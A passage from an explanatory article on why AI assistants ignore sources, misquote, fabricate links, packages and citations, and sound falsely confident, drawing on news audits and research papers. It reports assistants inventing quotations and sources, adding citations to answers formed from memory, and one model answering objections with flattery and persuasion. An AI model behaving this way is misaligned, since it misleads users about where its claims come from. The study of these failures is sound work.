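The HoH results are more encouraging. Llama-70B scored 88% on that benchmark when it had the current passage and no outdated one. The facts had probably changed too late for the tested models to have learned the new answers, so models can evidently use an updated fact from a clear source, even if changeable facts are harder on average.

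In her lecture, Augenstein also warns against generalizing from artificial conflicts. Her group found that real web pages people might use to check a claim rarely conflicted directly with a model's memory, and that models ignored these pages less often than they ignored text in the artificial conflicts. The rates in this section are therefore poor estimates of how often a working system ignores its sources.

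### How the two answers compete inside the model

A language model's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the token the model is processing. Its feed-forward blocks work partly as a store of facts. For the prompt about Poland, some of these components raise the probability of "London" and others raise that of "Warsaw".

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of attention heads in a model's later layers: "memory heads", which favour the learned answer, and "context heads", which favour the one in the text. Switching off selected context heads increased the models' use of memory by 44.0%, and switching off selected memory heads increased their use of the context by 38.5%. These changes show that the heads affect which answer the model gives.

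The heads do not divide neatly into two kinds. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the most influential heads contribute to both answers at once. As Fouilhé and colleagues describe that work, a head can even switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. A head that strengthens "London" in one prompt may strengthen "Warsaw" in another, so switching it off can help with one document and do harm with the next.

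Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at when one answer pulls ahead. After each layer ℓ, they converted the model's intermediate state into probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point, and calculated

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{answer in the text}) - \log P_\ell(\text{remembered answer})$$

A positive value means that the answer in the text scores higher than the answer from memory. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the competing signals meet late in the process.

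These findings don't yet predict whether a model will answer from the source or from memory. The same attention heads operate whether or not a prompt begins with "Of course", and researchers can't yet explain from the heads alone why that wording changes the answer so much.

### A removed function in pandas

Programming has many conflicts of this kind, because libraries change and old code stays online. Take `df.append()`, the pandas method that version 2.0 removed. Before removing it, the maintainers had marked it as deprecated, which means that it still worked but that programmers should stop using it. Suppose a developer pastes in the current documentation, which recommends `pd.concat()`, and asks for a line that adds a row to a table. Only the second of these lines works in version 2.0:

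```python
df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)
df = pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([new_row])], ignore_index=True)
```

The outcome largely depends on whether the model writes `df` or `pd` after `df =`. The pasted page makes `pd` more likely, while years of older programs in the training text make `df` more likely. Python lists also have an `append` method, which further reinforces the old form. Once the model has written `df.`, the most likely continuation is `append`, even if the documentation recommends something else.

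None of the experiments in this section asked models to write code, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do suggest what makes it more likely. A model can't easily follow an instruction to use only the document here, because the page explains one function and the model needs its memory for the rest of Python. Sun and colleagues found that memory interfered even when the instruction was clear.

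Other text in the context can also lead the model back to its remembered answer. In the study by Xie and colleagues, a single passage supporting that answer was enough to bring GPT-4 back to it about two-thirds of the time. Old calls to `df.append()` in the project act like that passage, and a call the model wrote earlier in the conversation may do the same.

A developer can test whether memory is the cause by using the method of Longpre and colleagues. The developer renames `pd.concat()` to something invented, such as `pd.stack_rows()`, in a copy of the documentation and repeats the request several times. If the model writes the invented name, it must have taken it from the page, whereas `df.append()` suggests that it answered from memory, as long as no old calls remain in the context. But the model might write `df.loc[len(df)] = new_row`, which adds a row in both versions of pandas if the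 rows are numbered from zero. The memorisation ratio would exclude that answer, even though the code works.

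## Why do models invent quotations and sources when real ones are at hand?

The third wrong answer about `find_user` included a quotation that appears nowhere in the file. The real docstring was one sentence long and already in the context. No version of the docstring ever contained the quoted words, so neither an outdated source nor memory of an earlier release can explain this error.

An invented quotation is one of four faults that people tend to lump together as made-up citations. An example with a fictional web server called Larch can show how they differ. Larch's documentation includes this passage: "Larch closes idle connections after 30 seconds. Set `idle_timeout` to change the limit." A user gives the page to a model and asks how long an idle connection stays open.

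| Fault | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | "30 seconds, according to the *Larch Tuning Guide*." | Larch has no tuning guide. |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | "30 seconds by default and 300 at most (Larch documentation)." | The page gives no maximum. |
| The quotation is altered or invented | "The documentation states that 'inactive connections are dropped after half a minute'." | The page contains no such sentence. |
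| The model added the citation to an answer it had already formed | "30 seconds (Larch documentation)." | The model took the number from memory because many servers use it. |

The last answer gives the right number and cites a page that supports it, but the model would still answer 30 seconds and cite the page if the page said 45. A reader can catch the missing guide by looking for it, the unsupported maximum by reading the page, and the false quotation by searching the page for its words, but none of these checks would reveal that the model didn't base the last answer on the page.

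### Why quotation marks don't make a model copy

A text editor's copy command reproduces a passage exactly. A language model has no copying mode for an opening quotation mark to switch on. It generates the words inside the marks one token at a time, and they match the source only if the model picks the source's next token every time. For a passage of *n* tokens, the probability of that is

$$P(\text{exact quotation}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

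where each *p* is the probability that the model picks the right token after getting all the earlier ones right. If every *p* were 0.99, the model would reproduce a 40-token sentence exactly only 67% of the time. At 0.999, it would succeed 96% of the time. These values are made up, but they show how a model can get nearly every word right and still misquote often.

Models can copy text well. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B could still copy the relevant sentence when it contradicted the model's memory. A sentence in the context makes its own words much more likely to appear in the output, but words with a similar meaning are also fairly likely. Once the model substitutes one word, it predicts the rest of the sentence from the altered version.

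*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives a clear example from their tests of AI assistants. The BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The BBC article that Perplexity cited quotes a union leader saying that members can't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

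The figure and the structure are the same, but most of the other words are now near-synonyms of the originals. One would expect this from a model that writes a sentence with the right meaning and puts it in quotation marks. The meaning has also shifted slightly, because mitigation doesn't have to involve compensation.

A model can't copy a source's original words if they aren't in its context. A search tool may give the model an extract or a summary instead of the full page. In a long coding session, the software may have replaced a file's text with a summary, and in a research system one model may receive only another model's notes. These steps can preserve the meaning but lose the wording. If the model then quotes the source, it has to make up the missing words or recall them from training.

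News reports can cause the same problem. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of US tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several outlets that quoted him also reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT then quoted him as saying "stupid trade war", and the journalist who checked the answer thought those reports had probably caused the error.

A heading can also lead a model to produce quotations. The Birmingham answer contained the heading "Key Quotes", which probably made quotations the most likely text to follow. Both quotations under it were wrong. One was the altered statement from the union leader, and the other was a statement attributed to the city council that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. Training may also make invented quotations more likely if it rewards guessing over leaving something out.

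### How often assistants misquote the news

The EBU and BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the same 30 questions, mostly in their own languages, and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then evaluated 2,709 answers.

Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which used the fewest quotations, so the combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity was about 10%.

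Some of the quotations had no apparent origin. Gemini put the phrase "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks in an answer about the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, but the cited source didn't contain it. In other quotations, a small change altered the claim. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity's answer about Turkey changed the ending to "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a finding about Turkey.

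A quotation can also be accurate word for word but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT said President Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the US "balanced and fair". The cited article made clear that the speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, a minister in his government. Searching the article for the exact words wouldn't reveal this mistake.

The BBC's first test, published in February 2025, produced a similar figure. According to Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. The two figures don't show a trend, because the first test counted quotations and the second counted answers that contained them. In the BBC's comparison of its own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

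The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a lot since the study, so its figures are weak evidence of how often current versions misquote. The participating broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants treat their work, although their published examples let readers compare the assistant's words with the original.

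Assistants made more mistakes with sources than with quotations. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster with phrases such as "according to" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The prompts may have contributed, because they named a broadcaster to use, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini met that request only by mentioning the broadcaster's name. People who don't name a source in their question might see this problem less often.

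In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

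The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. For its 200 excerpts, xAI's Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and it often made up a link even when it had identified the right article.

Real sources weren't always at hand in this test, because some publishers block the programs that collect pages for AI tools. A tool that couldn't reach an article should have declined to answer, but most of the tools gave wrong answers more often than they acknowledged a limitation. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt. So the test is better evidence that these tools invent details to fill gaps than it is of how often they do so in ordinary answers.

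### Links that never existed

A link that leads to an error page may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated these cases by searching for each broken link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classified links with an archived copy as stale and those without one as fabricated.

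They checked ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report with citations. The table shows the results for five of the systems.

| System | Links checked | Not working | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
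| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The ten systems fabricated 3% to 13% of their links. (The preprint's abstract gives 53,090 links for this test, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.) Gemini's deep research agent included about 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 15 fabricated ones. OpenAI's included 41 per report, of which one or two were fabricated.

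Even the highest of these rates is below some earlier results for models without web search. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4 when the models wrote scholarly references from memory. Also in 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Search appears to reduce the problem, although links and scholarly references aren't directly comparable.

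A model can invent a link even after searching the web because it generates links token by token, like any other text. Web addresses often follow patterns, such as a site's name followed by a section, a date or words from the headline, so a model can write a convincing one without having seen the page. Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research agents may blend patterns from several pages they have retrieved, and that OpenAI's agent may do better because it cites only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea because the companies don't publish how these systems work.

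A system that takes its links from an ageing search index should sometimes return stale links, which point to real pages that have since disappeared. Four OpenAI models with search returned no stale links. All their broken links were fabricated, which suggests that the models were generating links instead of taking them from search results. But each model had only 18 to 35 broken links, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

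Rao and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, but they could also be too high. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as fabricated. The rates could be too low because some websites show a working page for any address, which would make a fabricated link look real.

The researchers wrote urlhealth, a short program that classifies links as working, stale, probably fabricated or unknown. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

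Those figures may overstate how much the tool helps. The breakdown of the final answers still classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated, which is inconsistent with a total of only 0.6% not working. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, though most of those in a sample were accessible. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool and 46 in an earlier test without it, so it may have improved partly by citing fewer links.

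The model must also act on urlhealth's results. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5 nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Its answers still contained 48 fabricated links after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. In the news test, the Finnish broadcaster Yle called many of the references it checked "ceremonial citations", because they gave an impression of research without supporting the text.

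Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured this in nine AI search and deep research services. They asked each service 303 questions, some on debated issues and others from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They split the answers into statements and made two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites that source. In the support grid *F*, it is 1 if the source really supports the statement. Then

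$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}$$

If four of an answer's seven citations lead to supporting sources, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The researchers also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. A wrong citation beside a true statement lowers the accuracy score, but the statement still counts as supported if another listed source supports it.

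| Service, August 2025 | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did much better in deep research mode than with ordinary web search, but the other deep research services show that the mode alone doesn't ensure support. (The text of the preprint gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, in disagreement with its own table.)

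An unsupported statement may still be true. The model may have taken it from memory, or from a page that the service didn't list. The researchers also couldn't read about 15% of the links, often because of a paywall, so they presumably counted a statement as unsupported if its only support was on one of those pages.

Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%, because a citation can be accurate only if a listed source supports the statement. Both figures could be right if most of the accurate citations were for statements the researchers had excluded as irrelevant. A language model also made the roughly 80,000 judgements about support, and it agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 100 (a correlation of 0.62). The large differences between services are more reliable than any single percentage.

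### Where a research system loses its sources

Many deep research systems divide work among agents. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line.

They studied three open systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. To find where each mistake arose, they compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received. A sentence failed if that material didn't support it, if it relied on material that had arrived without a citation, or if the agent lost or left out citations the sentence needed.

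In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had a mistake, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several documents and 70.8% of those in the researchers' notes. Part of this gap comes from the test, because a snippet is copied text that automatically keeps its link to one document, so it can't have most of the citation errors that a summary can.

TrajectoryKit gives a better comparison than AI-Q because it uses the same small model at every stage. AI-Q's researchers run on a smaller model than its orchestrator, which might explain a difference in their mistake rates. In TrajectoryKit, the mistake rate was 14.9% for summaries of one document, 50.0% for the researchers' notes and 92.5% for the orchestrator's text. The later tasks are also harder, so the rise can't be due entirely to repeated summarising.

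Hirsch and colleagues also traced mistakes in the final reports back to their origin and attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's input may still have contained mistakes. The search starts with the final report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails the test, so it traces a mistake to a researcher agent only if the orchestrator passed that mistake on accurately. This makes the search more likely to attribute mistakes to the last agent.

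About 70% of the orchestrator's mistakes in AI-Q were citation problems. The orchestrator had received support for a claim but omitted some or all of the necessary citations, or it had relied on uncited material. In MS-Agent, some citations in the final report pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages. A reader would think these sources were invented, although real ones existed earlier in the process. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to attach invented, precise statistics to real sources that didn't contain them.

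Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. The researchers either gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes or told it not to use information without a citation. With each change, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from about 64% to 70%. That gain could be chance, since there were only 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points. The share of accurate citations rose from 88% to 94% with the snippets and to 91% with the instruction.

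These rates come from samples of 20 reports per system. A language model checked them, and its labels matched human judges' for 76% of 50 test sentences. The study measured whether claims kept their meaning and citations, so it doesn't show how often the agents altered quotations. But an agent that receives only a summary has no original wording to copy.

### Citations added to a finished answer

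A model usually writes a citation after the sentence it supports, so the citation can't have influenced that sentence, though the cited page may have, because it was in the context from the start. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for pages that match it.

This uncertainty dates back to the first AI search services. In a 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues had people check the citations of four of them, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. According to Rao and colleagues, the audit found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. But a page can support a sentence without having influenced the model, so the audit didn't measure how often the models used their sources. Liu told Stanford HAI, an AI institute, that it was unclear how often the models relied on what they had retrieved and how often they generated content of their own.

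In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. ("Faithful" usually means that an answer agrees with its source.) They found that up to 57% of citations weren't faithful in their sense, and called this fault post-rationalisation.

Later research hasn't made the fault visible to readers. Afendulev and colleagues used the capital of France to show that a model can give the same answer whether it drew on the document or on memory. The citation beside the answer can also be identical in both cases.

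In May 2025, as part of the news test, Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was and told it to use Yle's material where possible. ChatGPT named Pope Francis, who had died in April, and for part of its answer linked to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which didn't contain the claim. The model may have answered from memory and then added a link that seemed to satisfy the request. This can't be confirmed from the answer alone, because the outdated information could also have come from an old web page.

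Developers can test for this fault by altering a copy of the source, as in the test with the renamed pandas function. If the altered Larch page gives 45 seconds and the model still answers 30 and cites the page, the citation doesn't show where the number came from. The result applies only to that question, because a model can use the page for one fact and its memory for another.

A correct citation is useful even if the model didn't rely on the page, because the reader can check the claim. It can mislead if the page changes. Suppose Larch's developers raise the default to 45 seconds and update the documentation. The model may then cite the new page for the old number, and a user who trusts the link will assume the answer is up to date.

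### Invented packages, functions and files

Coding assistants can invent sources too, along with the things a program depends on. For example, a model might use either of these lines to add a row to a pandas table:

```python
df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)
df = df.add_row(new_row)
```

Calls to `append` and `add_row` both fail in pandas 2.0. The call to `append` is outdated, since it worked in earlier versions. The call to `add_row` is invented, because pandas has never had a method by that name, though it sounds plausible. Current documentation helps correct the first error because it explains what replaced `append`, but it doesn't mention `add_row`.

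Invented package names carry an extra risk. A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malicious code, which programmers who follow the model's recommendation would then install.

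In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and measured how often the models invented packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Many invented names came up again when the researchers repeated a request, which makes them easier for an attacker to predict. The models are now old, and they wrote the code without searching the package registry, so these rates don't show how often a current agent with search tools would make the same mistake.

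An assistant may also refer to a file that isn't in the project. Version history can show whether the file ever existed, as the Wayback Machine can for links. An agent that tries to open a missing file can recover from the error, as the agents that guessed a folder's location in aghub usually did. If it only mentions the file in its reply, nothing alerts it to the mistake.

There is much less evidence on how often coding assistants misquote comments, files or documentation. The news tests measured quotations directly, but in a very different kind of text, and the package study counted package names rather than quotations. Rao and colleagues say invented quotations are a problem that needs its own systematic study. Coding assistants might do better than news assistants when the whole file is in the context, and worse late in a long session, when only a summary of it remains.

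Programmers are also less likely to notice these errors by accident. An invented function usually causes an error when the program runs, but an invented quotation from the documentation does not. If a developer relies on it to decide how the code should behave, the tests may even be written to match it.

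## Why does the wrong answer sound certain?

The wording of the wrong answers so far doesn't show that they are wrong. "It returns `None`" is as firm as "It raises `UserNotFound`", and the invented quotation about retries is as firm as a real one. A model can write a firm sentence even when it is far from sure, though a reader may take the firmness as a sign that it is sure.

### How sure a model is, and how sure it sounds

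Suppose someone asks a model about the fictional Larch server without supplying its documentation. After "Larch closes idle connections after", the model might give "30" a probability of 55%, "60" a probability of 25%, and divide the rest among other numbers. The software picks "30", and the answer reads "Larch closes idle connections after 30 seconds." It would read the same if the probability had been 99%, because the reader sees the chosen token without its probability.

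The model can write "probably 30 seconds" instead of "30 seconds", but it has to generate "probably" like any other word. Whether it does depends on its training as well as on how much more probable 30 was than the other numbers. Manuals and encyclopaedias rarely hedge, so an answer in their style presumably won't either.

If the user asks for a percentage, the model generates that number in the same way, and nothing makes it report the 55%. In *TRACE*, most models' stated confidence didn't indicate which contradictions they had missed. Challenging the answer doesn't reliably expose doubt. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to point out a model's mistakes, and the model responded with more flattery and other persuasion the more they objected.

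The probability a model assigns to an answer internally, the confidence it states, and the tone of its prose are three different things. Either of the first two can be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

A model's probabilities can match its accuracy early in training and become less reliable later. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after it had learned to predict text, but matched it much less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. In a talk of the same name about this research, Vempala attributes such losses to training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as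 an error, though the GPT-4 measurements don't establish the cause.

Good calibration wouldn't prevent every confident mistake. A model that has just read the outdated docstring may give `None` a probability of 99%. Its confident tone then matches its internal probability, but the answer is still wrong because that probability is based on the docstring.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and Nachum, then at OpenAI, wrote "Why Language Models Hallucinate" with Vempala, of Georgia Tech, and Edwin Zhang. The paper first explains why a model that has only learned to predict text will make things up, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

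They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take it by accepting each statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. When there are many possible errors, a calibrated model's results on the quiz limit how well it can write:

$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate on the quiz}$$

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no clue to it and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold for accepting a date is 1 divided by the number of wrong dates, or 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the quiz wrong. Doubling that error rate gives 1, which is close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365 when it has to write a date.

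*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Both versions link the errors to facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, the average score for a guess with probability *p* of being right is

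$$E = p - L(1 - p)$$

With *p* at 0.3 and a penalty of 3, the average score is 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. The table gives it for other cases.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

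Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, *p*, is above *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2.) The HoH benchmark uses a penalty of 1, so models could score worse when given only an outdated passage than when given no useful passage.

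Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. Under this grading, a test that asks for a date gives full marks for a lucky "September 30" and none for a truthful "sometime in autumn", so a model that learns from such tests is not rewarded for being vague when it is unsure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. The paper also tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. At penalties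 of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Is the scoring really to blame?

The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not that the tests made models guess. Kalai and colleagues make the plausible claim that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Other causes could produce the same behaviour. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) suggests that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones.

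Some training evidence supports the argument. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews work by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained separate models for different error penalties. At high penalties, these models did better than a model combined with an external confidence cutoff. But a single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly to it.

The same review raises doubts about the proposed remedy of stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. One study found that abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose, and another found that instructing models to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, the models abstained more at higher penalties, but their negative scores show that they still answered too often.

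*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that better scoring may reduce some hallucinations but argues that it can't remove their cause, because a model has no mechanism for detecting that its answer lacks support. On this view, a model could learn to produce "I don't know" in familiar situations, but not to recognise when that answer is appropriate.

GPT-4o has some usable information about its own uncertainty, even if its prose doesn't convey it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers measured the model's internal confidence in its answers and then let it abstain. Low confidence predicted both errors and abstentions, and confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the other predictors tested, such as question difficulty.

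The objection is stronger when the problem lies in the source. A model's internal confidence can indicate that it has little evidence for choosing between 30 and 60 seconds, but not that a clearly worded page went out of date last month, unless something else in the context or the model's memory conflicts with the page. The guessing argument doesn't cover this case, because it explains how a model fills in missing information, and the outdated page already supplies an answer.

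Supplying documents doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to find the answer.

### When a passage turns "I don't know" into an answer

A search often returns text that is about the right subject but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with models of that time. It calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true, so an outdated page can be sufficient.

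In tests by Joren and colleagues, models declined to answer less often once they had passages to read. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop was desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the passages lacked the information they needed. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

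Newer tests suggest that whether a model abstains depends on the text it is given. *CLADE* (2026) removes the answer from a page either by deleting the sentence that contains it or by replacing the answer with its broader category. Across 481 multiple-choice questions, three small models abstained 28.5 percentage points more often with the sentence deleted than with no page at all. When the page gave only the category, the increase was 14.7 points. The models therefore answered more often than with the sentence deleted, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

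On one of these questions, all five models tested chose a particular bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining, some with stated confidence as high as 1.00. A list of options may encourage this kind of guess. When the models had to write their own answers to 120 of the questions, none named the exact answer from a page that gave only the category, and between 17.5% and 45% of answers gave just the category, which the page supported.

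*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the computer game *Minecraft*, whose makers keep adding to it. It gave the models a searchable collection of wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 300 questions about later additions. One was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

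Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without any passages, made up a value of eight. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so provided no points. Thakur and colleagues call this reply a premise denial. The same thing could happen with software. A model given last year's manual might tell a developer that a new function doesn't exist, when its only evidence is that the manual doesn't mention it.

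Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations, which included some models with reasoning both on and off. After a single retrieval of five passages, 38 of the configurations admitted ignorance significantly more often than without passages. This is the opposite of the decrease found in 2024, but the questions were also different, since none of these had an answer in the collection.

More searching undid some of the gain. When models could retrieve passages up to two more times, 30 of the 40 configurations answered "I don't know" less often, while average accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance also made "I don't know" answers less common in all 12 models tested, presumably because a better search finds passages that look more like an answer, even when no answer exists.

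Reasoning didn't reliably help. When models were given no passages, turning reasoning on made 8 of 13 give fewer "I don't know" answers, mainly because they denied the question's premise instead. Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to how often models answered "I don't know".

### How dates and hedges disappear

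A model can also sound more certain than its sources if it removes their qualifications. Suppose a search about Larch returns two passages. The release notes from March 2024 include "As of version 2, Larch closes idle connections after 30 seconds." A developer's post includes "In our tests, raising the limit to 60 seconds seemed to reduce failed uploads." A model might combine these into "Larch closes idle connections after 30 seconds, and raising the limit to 60 reduces failed uploads."

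The summary keeps both facts but omits the version, the date, the limited testing and the word "seemed". Each of these qualifies only one of the passages, so keeping them all would make the combined sentence long and awkward. The user didn't ask about versions, so "as of version 2" may seem unnecessary, although it is the only sign that the number might have changed.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured a closely related loss in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether a summary turned a finding about a specified group into a general claim, the past tense into the present, or a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT's summary changed this to "does not significantly increase". In another case, a drug had worked better than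 a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specified doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option".

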